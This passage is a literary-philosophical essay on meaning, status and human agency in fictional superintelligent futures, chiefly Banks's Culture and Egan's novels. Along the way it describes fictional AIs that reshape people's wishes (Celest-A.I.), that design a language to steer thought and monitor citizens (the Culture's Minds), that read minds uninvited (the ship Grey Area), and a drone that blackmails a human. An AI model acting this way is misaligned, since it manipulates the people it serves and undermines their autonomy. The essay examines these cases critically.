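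The pony requirement pushes Celest-A.I. further towards changing people. It can't satisfy a woman's wish to keep her human body by making her a pony, so it must either leave her unsatisfied or bring her to want something else. Prime Intellect errs in the opposite direction. It isn't allowed to interpret minds, so it takes people's requests literally and lets them reshape themselves. The people stimulating their pleasure centres have everything they now want, though many of them would have been appalled to foresee what they would become.

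We can judge a machine that changes people's values by whether they would have accepted the change beforehand, had they known how it would come about. Judging it only by their earlier values is too strict, since a good teacher also leaves students wanting new things, and most students would accept that. But a persuader like Celest-A.I. could talk people into accepting anything beforehand, so the test works only if they can decide without the machine, or with help from an adviser it doesn't control.

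Williams's second thoughts about his ending show how hard the test is to apply. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, he suggests that Caroline and Lawrence might wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten ninth chapter. Their life in the wilderness would then have been the machine's way of working out how to keep people happy in the long run, after learning that it can't rely entirely on what they think they need. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, he explains that a sequel he planned starts from the assumption that everybody wakes up in Cyberspace.

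On that reading, Prime Intellect finally gives Caroline the life she said a human being must have, one she has to work for, by letting her believe that she has escaped. The wilderness gives her the struggle she complained was missing from Cyberspace, but she also wanted to be rid of the machine, and she isn't. Williams expects that she would be furious when she woke, and he mentions controlled forgetting as one thing Prime Intellect might try next.

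## What each future assumes about meaning

Caroline complains that Cyberspace leaves her nothing to work for. People who say this about an easy life may mean that nobody needs them, that nothing holds their attention, or that their days don't add up to anything even though they have plenty to do. These complaints can occur separately. A night watchman can be useful but bored, a crossword addict can be absorbed without being useful to anyone, and a surgeon can be useful and absorbed for forty years and still feel that the work didn't add up to anything.

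If machines are kind and far more capable than people, being useful to others is the source of meaning most at risk, because the machines can do better whatever one person might do for another. Absorbing pursuits are safer, since people already lose themselves in things nobody needs. It is harder to say what happens to the feeling that a life makes sense as a whole, partly because that feeling depends on how long the life is.

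Stross's characters hardly face the problem of finding meaning, because their world is in trouble and they can be useful in it. Manfred gives away ideas that make other people rich, and Amber campaigns to get everyone out of the Vile Offspring's way. Banks and Egan imagine kinder futures without that trouble, so they have to give their characters another source of meaning.

### Feeling useful in the Culture

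*Amputation of Destiny* quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* that describes a civilisation able to satisfy every desire from within itself except the urge not to feel useless. Its people and machines share this urge and satisfy it through Contact, whose good works among less advanced peoples are, according to the novel, the only justification for the easy life everyone else enjoys.

Banks's essay also describes a little useful work within the Culture. Some factories need an intelligent supervisor, and the Culture can raise or lower the amount of supervision to match how many people want to do it. The supervisors have this work because they enjoy it, much as a small child helps to bake a cake. Contact's work is more serious, since the people it helps would be in trouble even if no one in the Culture wanted a purpose. But most people in the Culture never work in Contact and, in Banks's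 phrase, only feel "vicariously useful". People feel something similar when they take pride in their country's doctors abroad, though they have at least helped to pay for the doctors' travel.

Banks tests a more personal kind of usefulness in *Look to Windward*. Ziller, a composer of the Chelgrian species whose premiere everyone wants to attend, lives in exile on a Culture Orbital. He asks the Mind that runs the Orbital whether it could write music like his, and it could. He then asks the Mind's avatar, a silver body it uses for conversation, why he or anybody else should write a symphony at all. Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes* reproduces the exchange at length.

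The avatar says that Ziller gets the feeling of achievement. Leaving that aside, Ziller asks what the point would be for the listeners. The avatar says they would know that one of their own species wrote it. Ziller supposes that nobody tells them, or that they don't care. The avatar replies that people who don't know are missing part of the comparison, and that it has never met a group of humans who didn't care. It then compares Ziller to a mountaineer who struggles for days to reach a summit and finds a party there eating a picnic, having come by aircraft. The climber could have flown too, but he wanted the struggle, and the picnic doesn't take that away.

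The climbing comparison answers the worry that people can't stay absorbed in something machines do better. People still play chess decades after computers surpassed them, and most don't seem bothered. But Ziller had asked about the listeners, and climbers don't climb for the people at the top. The avatar's earlier remark that listeners care who wrote the music is the better answer, because the Mind can't give them music written by Ziller, however well it composes.

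The Mind doesn't follow its own advice. It tells Ziller that the struggle is enough, but billions of lives depend on its own work. Elsewhere in the novel, it says it means to stay and protect the Orbital's people for as long as they need it, to repay a debt for those it killed eight hundred years earlier.

### Can good works justify a life?

Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Culture can't rely on good works to give its humans' lives meaning. If those lives are good enough, they need no outside justification, and if they aren't, the lives themselves need to change. Preventing suffering also can't give lasting meaning, because one day there will be no more victims. Worst of all, the Minds could do the good works better and faster, so the humans' part in them can hardly justify the humans' lives.

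The Culture is in no immediate danger of running out of people to help, because Banks's galaxy has tens of thousands of species that might yet develop space travel. A more awkward problem is that its contentment relies on others being badly off. A good doctor would similarly be delighted if disease ended, but would then need something else to do.

The point about the Minds is the strongest. A Mind has so much spare capacity that it could take over a human's task in Contact with almost no effort. If it could also do the task better, the person's contribution is zero or slightly negative. Most of us are already replaceable, but not in this way. A nurse is useful even if the hospital could hire another, because the other nurse would leave some other post unfilled and somewhere a patient would go without care. *Consider Phlebas* allows for a handful of humans whose judgement the Minds themselves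 value, but that doesn't help the rest of the thirty trillion.

Banks writes that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not." The Culture considers the question of life's meaning meaningless, because an answer would need a moral standpoint outside any that we can understand. This view deals fairly well with the demand for justification, since nobody has to earn the right to exist, but it works less well for usefulness. A person can decide that helping others matters most to them, but can't decide that the others need the help. Banks writes that Contact lets people *feel* useful, and the feeling seems to be enough for him, whereas Yudkowsky wants people to actually be useful.

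Alan Jacobs makes a different complaint about the Culture, quoted in a short post in The New Atlantis. Banks says that his people have everything they want, yet his plots keep returning to unfulfilled desires. A novelist has little choice about this, but Jacobs adds that people of whom no stories can be told are not people in any sense we would recognise. That goes too far, because plenty of happy marriages would make dull novels. A contented citizen of the Culture may have a good life, even if the novels can't show us much of it.

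### Peer and the table legs

Three years before *Diaspora*, Egan (1994), in *Permutation City*, imagined a character who finds meaning only in being absorbed in what he is doing. Peer, a software copy of a man called David Hawthorne, lives unnoticed among the Elysians, the software people of a simulated city. His exoself, the program that manages his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals, and he enjoys each one completely while it lasts. Late in the book he is making table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he mastered higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory, the study of symmetry. Earlier, he spent 67 years studying the brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets as both cast and audience.

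Peer's pursuits are of no use to anyone, and he doesn't mind that the Elysian mathematicians will never hear of his theorems. They don't build toward anything either, because chance decides which comes next. If absorption were enough to give a life meaning, his would be close to ideal.

Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. In *Complex Novelty*, another post in his series on futures worth living in, he argues that carving the 162,329th leg teaches Peer nothing the earlier ones didn't, and that a mind which changes so little hardly experiences time. He takes Egan to mean that people who have done some mathematics, written some operas and solved consciousness have nothing better left to do. A commenter under the post read it differently, and I think correctly as far as the text goes. The exoself picks tasks at random and Peer expects the next one soon, so he hasn't exhausted the interesting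 ones.

Monotony may not explain why Peer's life disturbs us either. A furniture maker who turned twenty table legs a day, 250 days a year, would make as many as Peer in about 32 years. We might call that a hard or narrow working life, but it wouldn't horrify anybody, because some 40,000 households would have tables. Peer's legs pile up in a warehouse. The furniture maker would also have come to like the trade, or to put up with it, by doing it. Peer's liking is complete on the first day, and he could have had the same liking for counting sand just as easily.

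*Attempting Immortality*, Farnell's (2000) study of the novel, describes how Peer changes his past as well as his present until he is an endless series of people with almost no memory linking them. He eventually gives up the idea that there is one real Peer, and Farnell suggests that he may have gone from transforming himself to dying. Someone who is always being replaced can't get bored, but then it isn't clear that anyone has escaped boredom.

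### Outlooks

Citizens in *Diaspora* can use an outlook, a program in the exoself that holds a chosen set of values and tastes in place by adjusting the mind whenever it drifts. It does nearly the opposite of Peer's exoself, which keeps changing what he loves.

Inoshiro installs an outlook after the gamma-ray burst. Reboil describes this as adopting Buddhism and permanently losing the will to strive, a comparison that is slightly unfair to Buddhists, who generally have to work at detachment. Inoshiro is one of the few citizens in the book who have been indisputably useful. Ve went to warn the fleshers and then saw them die. Being useful hurt ver, and the outlook removes the pain by removing the concern that caused it.

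Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier from *Look to Windward* who appears on the Goodreads page, faces the same choice and refuses. He has lost his wife, and an official assures him that life will one day seem worthwhile again. He says he would rather feel as he does now forever than feel better, because the person who felt better would no longer be the one who loved her. Inoshiro's friends could likewise say that the person who cared about the fleshers has gone and somebody calmer has taken vis place.

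Konishi's rules forbid them to intervene. In the opening chapter, Egan explains that a citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages with a mind too damaged to authorise help, and that the founders accepted this to preserve autonomy. An outlook that makes its owner content to keep it has a similar effect, because only the owner may remove it and no longer wants to.

Dynamic Subspace's *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan* (2014) compares *Diaspora* with Egan's short story "Axiomatic", and finds that both leave the reader to decide whether permanently changing one's own personality is reckless or inspired. In "Axiomatic", a man whose wife died in a robbery buys a brain implant that will make him believe, for three days, that human life is worth nothing, so that he can kill the robber. After the killing, he misses the certainty so much that he buys a permanent implant. He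 chose freely both times, but the first implant had already changed him when he made the second choice. Inoshiro chose only once, though in grief, and vis contentment afterwards is almost no evidence of whether the choice was wise, because anyone with that outlook would be content.

### Completion and boredom

Paolo, the son whom Orlando had after his rescue, dies for a less desperate reason. He and Yatima have followed the Transmuters, an ancient alien people, from one universe to the next, and at the end of the trail he decides to stop. In a scene that Jacobs quotes in his New Atlantis post on the novel, Paolo says that the Transmuters played out every possibility within themselves and that he has done the same. He has found what he came for and there is nothing more for him, so he calls his end "completion" and denies that it is death. No other character in these books is so sure that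 a life can be complete, which for Paolo means that no possibilities are left to play out.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument that something like this must happen to anyone who lives long enough. "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about a singer, Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. The elixir has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years, and everything now bores her and leaves her cold. When the time comes to take it again, she refuses and dies.

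Williams's explanation relies on what he calls categorical desires. We have some desires only on the assumption that we will be alive, such as wanting a comfortable bed tonight. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives us a reason to be alive in the first place. For an endless life to be worth wanting, he says, the person who lives it must be me, and that person's life must have something to do with what I care about now. If my character stays roughly the same, then sooner or later everything that could matter to someone with my character will have happened to me, and my categorical desires will run out. If my character keeps changing, the desires can go on forever, but eventually they will have so little to do with my present ones that I have no particular reason to look forward to that life.

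The novels illustrate this surprisingly well, whether or not their authors intended it. People in the Culture keep the same abilities for three centuries and die at about the age when Makropulos gave up. Paolo stays himself and eventually runs out of reasons to go on. Peer always has reasons to continue, but he stops being anyone in particular.

Jacobs would say that Williams and Paolo both assume that the value of life depends entirely on novelty. He criticizes Egan for this assumption and, following the critic Edward Mendelson, calls it a recent prejudice. According to Mendelson, hardly anyone connected repetition with boredom until about two hundred years ago. The damned in Dante's Hell complain that their suffering is eternal, but never that it is repetitive. Jacobs thinks that the body, unlike the mind, delights in the return of each morning, and he says he doesn't know of a science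 fiction novel that takes the body's side.

This criticism is a fair reading of Paolo, and Yatima doesn't challenge him, but it doesn't fit the whole of *Diaspora*. Egan gives the newborn orphan drives to seek both novelty and recurring patterns, and its growing mind rewards itself for balancing them. The orphan becomes Yatima, who says ve isn't ready to stop when Paolo does, and turns to mathematics. *Permutation City* is already partly the novel Jacobs wants, since Peer loves repetition intensely, though he needs software to do it.

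Philosophers have made a similar reply to Williams without appealing to the history. John Martin Fischer argued in 1994 that we want some pleasures only once or a few times, while others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable if we space them out. Makropulos may have relied too heavily on the first sort. This seems right to me, but it shows only that a very long life needn't be unpleasant. Someone who looks forward to lunch each day has a reason not to mind being alive, but Williams was asking for more than that.

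Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the important things run out. In *Complex Novelty*, he concedes that learning uses up its own pleasures, because nobody can have the same insight twice. But each insight also brings harder problems within reach, and he thinks the supply of worthwhile problems grows faster than a mind at any given level could use it up. He supports this with the Busy Beaver numbers. Each is the longest that any simple idealised computer with a given number of internal states can run before stopping. For one to five states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. No single program can calculate every number in the series, which Yudkowsky calls suggestive but not conclusive evidence that bigger machines keep behaving in ways that no earlier insight covers.

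A commenter wasn't persuaded, and couldn't see how solving the nth random mathematical problem was any better than turning the nth table leg. The growth that Yudkowsky describes also faces Williams's dilemma. To keep reaching new problems, a person has to keep getting cleverer, and someone who does so without limit will probably end up about as far from their present self as Peer does. But Yudkowsky's person changes by learning, so at each stage they can at least understand why their previous self wanted to move on. I would find that change easier to accept than Peer's, though I'm not sure Williams would have.

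### Games, pledges and cups of tea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest treatment of the general problem. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. In the resulting post-instrumental condition, no practical purpose requires human effort, and technology can also reshape human nature.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two levels of redundancy. In shallow redundancy people lose their jobs, and Bostrom thinks that a culture of leisure, with good education in arts, sports, nature and conversation, would largely make up for the loss. Deep redundancy also removes the reasons for doing things in one's free time. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can condition the body overnight, and nobody needs to study if a machine can edit knowledge into the brain. The Culture has mostly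 stopped at the shallow level, since its people still study throughout their lives and climb mountains on foot. Peer, who can have any skill or enthusiasm he likes, lives at the deep level.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, presents Bostrom's suggestions as answers to people with stricter and stricter standards for what counts as cheating. People who don't object to artificial bliss can have it. Those who want more can appreciate great art, with minds upgraded for the purpose, or enjoy small pleasures that never grow dull. Bostrom's example is the 162,330th cup of tea, on one's two hundredth birthday. The number is one more than Peer's tally of table legs, which I assume is a joke.

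People who want drama and the chance of failure can have sports and games. Bostrom also uses the example of climbing a mountain, and points out that a helicopter can already take us up. For people who insist on making a difference to somebody, he suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb prevents real unhappiness. Alexander calls this gimmicky, and it has the same weakness as the Culture's factory supervisors, since the need exists only to give somebody the satisfaction of meeting it. Rituals do better, because if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, no machine can do it for them.

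The philosopher John Danaher posed a narrower choice in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He expects machines to take over most paid work and thinks we should welcome it. People could then enhance themselves by merging with technology to keep up with the machines and stay useful. Or they could turn to what he calls a virtual utopia, a life of games and similar pursuits whose outcomes matter little beyond the pursuits themselves. Danaher sees the appeal of enhancement but prefers the games. He worries that enhanced people would keep competing and working much as we do now, while depending more on their devices. Games would still let people develop skills, make friends and behave well or badly towards each other.

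*Accelerando* supports his worry. Its characters enhance themselves to keep up, and staying useful under Economics 2.0 requires surgery that leaves nothing of the original person. Yudkowsky would still choose enhancement, but at a slower pace. He objects that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences and so can't become part of the story of a life. Banks seems to partly agree, since Gurgeh, his great game player, is bored at the start of *The Player of Games*.

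Danaher takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would have nothing left to do except play, but he wasn't confident they could bear it. His hero predicts that they will decide a life of games isn't worth living, and persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones or that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. These people would be much like Banks's supervisors.

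In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander questions whether games would survive at all. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly who has talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict every lift from a person's genes and regimen, the contest would come down to who missed a session for a funeral. Among people in robot bodies, the best-built body would win. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the helpful machines don't operate and a climber who falls really dies. Such a zone would need a rule on whether to rescue climbers who change their minds as they fall. Alexander also imagines people spending a century as Napoleon with no memory of utopia, which would let them feel useful without being useful. This is much the same as Roger Williams's idea that Caroline's wilderness was a simulation.

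Hanson, another critic, says on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom asks how people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies, would like to spend eternity, and has little to say about honour, conquest or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Future people will probably differ from us more than we differ from our ancestors, which is a good reason not to treat any list of worthwhile pursuits as final, although Bostrom isn't really making a forecast.

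According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life requires pursuing what is good in a way that produces some good. Bostrom admits that people in his utopia couldn't do this, but replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and that great happiness might make up for any missing meaning. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom neither defends his theory of meaning against its rivals nor explains how to weigh happiness against meaning, so we can't tell whether the trade is a good one. Banks likewise gives the Culture's citizens pleasure and a share in Contact's good works, and leaves readers to judge whether these are enough.

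### What uploading changes

Uploading gives people far more time, which makes boredom a bigger danger, and far more control over their own minds, which lets them cure it. So it mostly replaces the problem of finding worthwhile things to do with the problem of deciding what to find worthwhile, which people in ordinary bodies seldom face. Peer and Inoshiro can base that decision only on their present wants, which they can also change. Brain editing would create the same problem for biological people, as Bostrom says, and Culture people have a mild form of it because of their drug glands.

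Uploading does little to make people useful. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, Konishi's citizens are safe underground and need nothing from one another, while Carter-Zimmerman's citizens find a purpose only because a danger they don't understand might come back.

In one respect, becoming software may make it harder to be useful. The kinds of usefulness that survive best beside superior machines depend on who does the work, as when listeners want music by one of their own or a grandmother wants her own family to remember her. Software people can be copied, and then no particular copy is needed. Paolo is calm partly because other versions of him are alive elsewhere, and Yatima agrees that this means nothing has been lost. But those versions are in other universes, so they can't keep Yatima company.

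## What each future assumes about status

The word "status" has three meanings. Rank is a person's place among their fellows, who can admire someone nobody needs. Moral status is the claim to count at all, and someone nobody admires still has rights. The standing of a kind is how one sort of mind looks beside another, as a human does beside a Mind, and it arises only when more than one kind of mind exists.

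Gurgeh, Banks's game player, shows how widely different kinds of status can diverge. Other humans think he is the best at what he does, but to a Mind he is something like a pet. The Culture would treat his murder exactly as it would treat an unknown person's.

### Rank in the Culture

Wealth gives nobody higher status in the Culture, because anyone can have more or less anything they ask for. The few human posts in public life usually rotate. Banks writes that the only real value there is sentimental. People still care what others think of them, and Culture manners rely on this. Offenders lose invitations and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. This is a fairly strong sanction for most people, though not for a hermit. It is much like gossip in a village with no court of appeal, except that someone who falls out with people on one Orbital can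 always move to another.

The Culture gives would-be tyrants games to play. Whole Orbitals are devoted to these games, though most are virtual, and in the deepest ones a player can forget that the real world exists. A determined megalomaniac may get a private starship as a status symbol, but most people think this wasteful, and Contact will follow the ship to any planet where its owner hopes to become a god. Such a person wants a rank that others have to recognise, but people are free to ignore any rank the Culture offers.

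Gurgeh's rank is the harmless kind. Walter (2015), in *The Player of Games*, asks how anyone can feel special in a world of absolute equality, and finds that Gurgeh tries to do so by mastering games. This doesn't satisfy Gurgeh. The review *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010) points out that he cares about winning in a rather un-Cultured way, and that he wonders whether a gambling game loses something in a society without money. When a drone offers to help him cheat his way to a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has ever had, he accepts, and the drone then blackmails him. All he has to lose is other people's good opinion, so rank evidently still matters a great deal to some people in the Culture.

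Contact sends Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, where a game decides every position from junior clerk to emperor. This gives him the stakes he wanted, but the game is rigged. The supposedly random draw for the opening round never puts more than one woman in a group of ten, so the other nine can gang up on her. When Gurgeh keeps winning, officials make him help fake reports that he has lost. He becomes crueller and more possessive as he plays. Banks slants the story against Azad, as the reviewer complains, but he is right that when a great deal depends on rank, the people at the top have a strong reason to fix the contest.

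The philosopher Joseph Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* helps to explain why rank matters so little in Banks's utopia. Heath argues that a society's values usually fit its practical needs. Societies under constant threat of war celebrate soldiers, and those with factories prize punctuality. For most of history, cultures spread because they helped people to organise armies, farms and governments better than their rivals did. Heath thinks this advantage is disappearing because modern societies have converged on the same solutions, markets and bureaucracies. Once technology solves the remaining practical problems, cultures can compete only on how attractive they are, much as a chain letter spreads because it gets people to pass it on. The Culture wins that contest by offering parties, sex and drugs, and Contact spreads its values to everyone else.

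Heath's argument has consequences for rank, though he says little about it directly. If societies honour soldiers because they need soldiers, then a society that needs nobody in particular has no common reason to honour one person above another. Admiration then depends on taste, so some people will admire Gurgeh and others climbers or composers, with no general ranking to connect them. Heath also describes a long shift from identities people are born into towards identities they choose. In the Culture people can choose their sex, their looks and, by his account, any set of skills, which leaves them with less and less basis for choosing.

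Heath's claim that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself is more doubtful. Banks writes in his essay that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture or draw away their best people. A culture that had evolved purely to spread would surely welcome converts. Heath can reply that the Culture's people sincerely believe they are doing the right thing, and that this self-deception helps it spread. But then recruiting and refusing to recruit would both support his theory, which makes it hard to test. The consequence for rank holds either way, because it depends only on nobody being needed.

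### Manfred's reputation

In Stross's *Accelerando*, a person can still live off a good reputation. Manfred gives away his ideas and in return never has to pay for anything. In the opening chapter, a consumer group covers his hotel suite in Amsterdam and a Scottish band pays for his public transport. He has staff travel rights with six airlines, though he has never worked for one. Law firms file his patents for free, and he signs the rights over to a foundation. When a stranger in a bar recognises him and rushes for the door, Manfred's first thought is that he had better buy more server time before the crowd arrives.

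This kind of rank counts only among certain people. Manfred is a legend among people who work on intellectual property, but his father thinks he is a scrounger, and the tax authorities are sure that nobody could live like this without racketeering. Stross mentions the respect of Manfred's parents as something money can't buy.

Reputation matters more for Manfred than for Gurgeh, because Manfred depends on it for his living. If disgraced, Gurgeh would keep his house and food, but Manfred would lose his bed, much as Wright's Phaethon loses his immortality when everybody shuns him. A gift economy can therefore put more pressure on people than the Culture's manners can, though both work through other people's opinions.

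Giving also earns status only while the giver has something rare to give. One of Manfred's own patents covers using software to generate and patent every possible invention that fits a problem's description. Thanks to his own efforts, machines can already do part of the work that supports him. By the time Economics 2.0 shuts out unaltered humans, the strongest minds have little use for a human's ideas, even as a gift.

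### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks's phrase "passengers, pets and parasites" covers both a starship's humans and its independent drones, which are machines of roughly human intelligence. So the difference in status is between the Minds and everyone else, biological or machine.

He repeated the description to Conyers (2011) in *In conversation with David Conyers*, and added that humans in a way give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". That sounds kinder, but a lonely owner might say the same about a pet. He also said that a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about.

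Readers disagree about how worrying this is. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to* calls the Minds everybody's older sibling, with deep friendships on both sides, but finds it hard not to see humans and drones as the Minds' pets. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie, who finds the humans in *Excession* subsidiary to a plot that the Minds play out "over their heads".

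Culture humans differ from pets because no Mind owns them, whereas an owner can sell a dog, neuter it or have it put down. They can also leave or call a vote, which a dog can't. But like pets, they depend on the goodwill of somebody far stronger for their good treatment. The MetaFilter commenter says the Culture is egalitarian because the Minds want it to be, and that Banks just assumes they would. That worry is about who holds power, and it would remain even if the Minds thought humans were wonderful.

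Many of the citizens in Egan's *Diaspora* look down on life in the flesh, as Alan Jacobs argues in The New Atlantis. He takes their phrase "bacteria with spaceships" as contempt for minds that have bodies, but the line is about conquering the galaxy because you know no better, so the contempt is probably for spreading without a reason. Yet citizens also take part in the long search for survivors after the gamma-ray burst, so they can think very little of fleshers' way of life and still think that every flesher matters.

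### Does being outclassed do any harm?

*Amputation of Destiny* argues that something would be wrong even if the Minds treated people perfectly and never took advantage of their position. Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children supposedly save Narnia, but Aslan does the work and has no obvious need of them. Yudkowsky expects that many people would rather live without the Minds, and remain the main characters in their own story, if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom either way.

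Even if Yudkowsky is right, preferring a world without somebody doesn't show that they do harm. Plenty of people would secretly prefer not to have a more talented sister. He also concedes that the universe is probably large enough to contain vast numbers of minds far greater than ours, and this doesn't trouble him. He objects to having them on the same playing field. This suggests that the harm comes from losing the roles people would otherwise have had, much more than from being inferior.

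One of his commenters replied that people need something like the Minds to protect them from those who seek glory by conquest. Yudkowsky would get that protection from a very powerful machine that isn't conscious, at least at first. People don't feel outranked by a crane, and perhaps they wouldn't feel outranked by a guardian that wasn't conscious.

The evidence from games is less comforting. Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. AlphaGo had no feelings about him and treated him neither well nor badly. But most Go players kept playing, as most chess players had after computers surpassed them. The loss of status seems to fall mainly on people near the top, who could reasonably hope to be the best.

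People also tend to compare themselves with those close to them. The Greek poet Hesiod observed that potters resent other potters. A child who grows up on an Orbital, with a Mind that has always been there, may feel no more diminished by it than we do by the sun. The first generation to live beside such minds would find it harder, because they would remember when nothing was cleverer than humans. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about that generation. He allows that people created later might have a different emotional makeup and not feel overshadowed.

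On this evidence, being outclassed can hurt people even when they are treated well, but some feel it more than others, and the hurt may not last beyond the people who lived through the change. It is a reason to take care in creating superior machine minds, but it would give someone born into the Culture little reason to regret that the Minds exist.

### Who counts

In Banks's Culture, moral status depends on consciousness, not ability. Humans and conscious machines each have one vote, and the Culture defines murder as causing irretrievable brain death in a human or total loss of personality in an AI. The computers that run its factories would astonish us, but they are not conscious, and the AIs regard them as glorified calculators. Using them means that no conscious machine has to do the drudgery.

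In *Use of Weapons*, as Heath notes, the Culture's insult for people who think that only human experience has value in itself is "carbon fascists", and Contact works to keep such people out of power elsewhere. The retired politician Beychae remarks that the Culture thinks everyone should believe in machine sentience and also that machines should run every civilisation, and that fewer people want the latter. He is right to separate these ideas, because a society could give machines full rights without putting them in charge, just as it gives full rights to people who never hold office.

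Equal votes don't settle every question about status. A reader commenting on Heath's essay compares the way the Culture designs its drones with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where technicians damage some babies' brains so that the children will enjoy their place in society. Banks says the Culture designs its AIs to want to live and to find their own thoughts rewarding. But he also says the limits it sets are very broad, and Culture humans are born with thousands of alterations that they didn't choose either. The important difference from Huxley is that nobody designs the drones to be content with a lower place in society.

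Software starts from a much worse position in *Accelerando*. In the first chapter, a voice claiming to be a Russian intelligence agency's AI phones Manfred because it wants to defect, and it is terrified of lawsuits over the software it runs on. A human, it says, needn't fear that a cereal company will repossess his intestine for digesting unlicensed food. Manfred suggests putting copies of itself on public networks so that nobody could delete it, but the caller refuses because it would lose its autonomy. The caller turns out to be the uploaded lobsters. When Manfred asks Bob Franklin, an investor, to take them on, Franklin objects that they are only software. Manfred warns that people will say the same about Franklin once his body fails and he has uploaded.

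This is a good argument, because Franklin can't exclude the lobsters for being software without excluding his own future self, though he could still exclude them for being lobsters. By the later chapters the law treats human uploads as people, which also makes Amber liable for another copy's debts.

### Would uploading restore people's standing?

Someone who dislikes the idea of being a pet might hope to upload, think faster and meet the machines as something closer to an equal. But if uploading made everyone ten times as able, nobody's rank among other people would change. If some people benefited more than others, each place one person gained would be a place someone else lost. The economist Fred Hirsch made the same point about economic growth in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), remarking that if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better.

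The first few to upload would gain status over everyone still biological. The rest would then have a reason to follow, and once they had, everyone would have the same rank as before. Anyone who had valued their body would have given it up without rising in rank.

Copying could make competition for status worse. If the best player of a game makes a thousand copies of herself, the second-best player drops to 1,002nd without playing any worse.

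More people can come first if there are more contests. With thirty trillion people and one serious game for every million of them, the Culture would have thirty million champions. Heath's world of separate tastes makes this easier because nobody has to agree on which game matters most. One of Yudkowsky's commenters proposed instead to create many new people who care little about status, so that everyone alive today could be impressive to somebody. This would raise the rank of people alive today by adding places beneath them, but they would be creating others to look up to them and treating those others somewhat like pets.

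The gap between people and machines can close because their ranking isn't fixed. Suppose a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, and uploading makes people 800 times faster, as it does in *Diaspora*. The machine is then only 1,250 times faster. If the machine also becomes 800 times faster, it is again a million times faster than people. Uploading narrows the gap only as long as people improve faster than the machines do.

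Iain M. Banks told Conyers that machines built from scratch would always be better than humans who had rebuilt themselves. He said this is why the humans in his Culture novels, having tried everything, went back to being recognisably human and stopped competing. A person who became software about as capable as a drone would gain no status with the Minds either, since Banks ranks drones with humans.

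Yudkowsky's people, who would gradually grow into Minds, could close the gap completely. But another commenter pointed out that among six billion people somebody will want to grow as fast as possible, and will soon be far ahead of the rest. The commenter says it would be an odd moral stance to hold that person back because others aren't ready. If that person went ahead, the others would live beside a superior neighbour instead of a superior machine, and if Hesiod was right that potters envy other potters, most people would find the neighbour harder to bear.

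## What each future assumes about agency

People can accept being outranked by machines and still object to being managed by them. People in the Culture run their own lives and have an equal vote, but machines settle most of what happens. Egan's citizens have no machine rulers, but the Konishi polis protects them so thoroughly that nobody can rescue them. In both futures, people have far more control over their own lives than over wider events, and their say in shared decisions depends on what they are allowed to know.

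### Control over one's own life

Nobody in the Culture has to work, obey a law or stay where they are. Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, still calls the Minds' control absolute, and compares the Culture to a sugar bowl whose inhabitants don't realise they are in one. The novels give this some support. Alan Jacobs notes in The New Atlantis that the Mind of an Orbital monitors everybody living there to make sure they are content. People can tell it to stop, and it seems to comply, at least for a while.

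The Minds also influence what people want. They invented Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. While Gurgeh is in the Empire of Azad, he speaks almost nothing but the local language, and Flere-Imsaho, the drone looking after him, watches his character coarsen. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* quotes the drone's worry about this. The drone has heard from the Minds that Culture people who go without Marain for long tend to change, and it thinks the local language emphasizes aggression where Marain would emphasize cooperation. Jacobs adds that Gurgeh starts to play in the Culture's style, spreading authority across the board, only after speaking Marain again.

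Any first language may shape its speakers a little, and nobody chooses theirs, but English wasn't designed to make its speakers agree with its designers. A citizen who approves of the Culture's values can't quite rule out that the Minds instilled that approval, although the same values would appeal to many people who have never heard Marain.

The Culture's harshest restraint leaves offenders free to think whatever they like. The Culture offers a murderer treatment, which they may refuse, and assigns them a lifelong companion called a slap-drone, which stops them from killing again. Gurgeh tells a foreigner that people with a slap-drone get few party invitations, which he calls "social death". Banks mentions milder restraints for people who are merely violent.

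Fetlińska points out that thought and memory are practically the only private property the Culture recognises. Only manners protect them, and a ship called *Grey Area* looks into people's minds anyway. Other ships despise it and call it *Meatfucker*, but one LessWrong reader remarks that none of them stops it.

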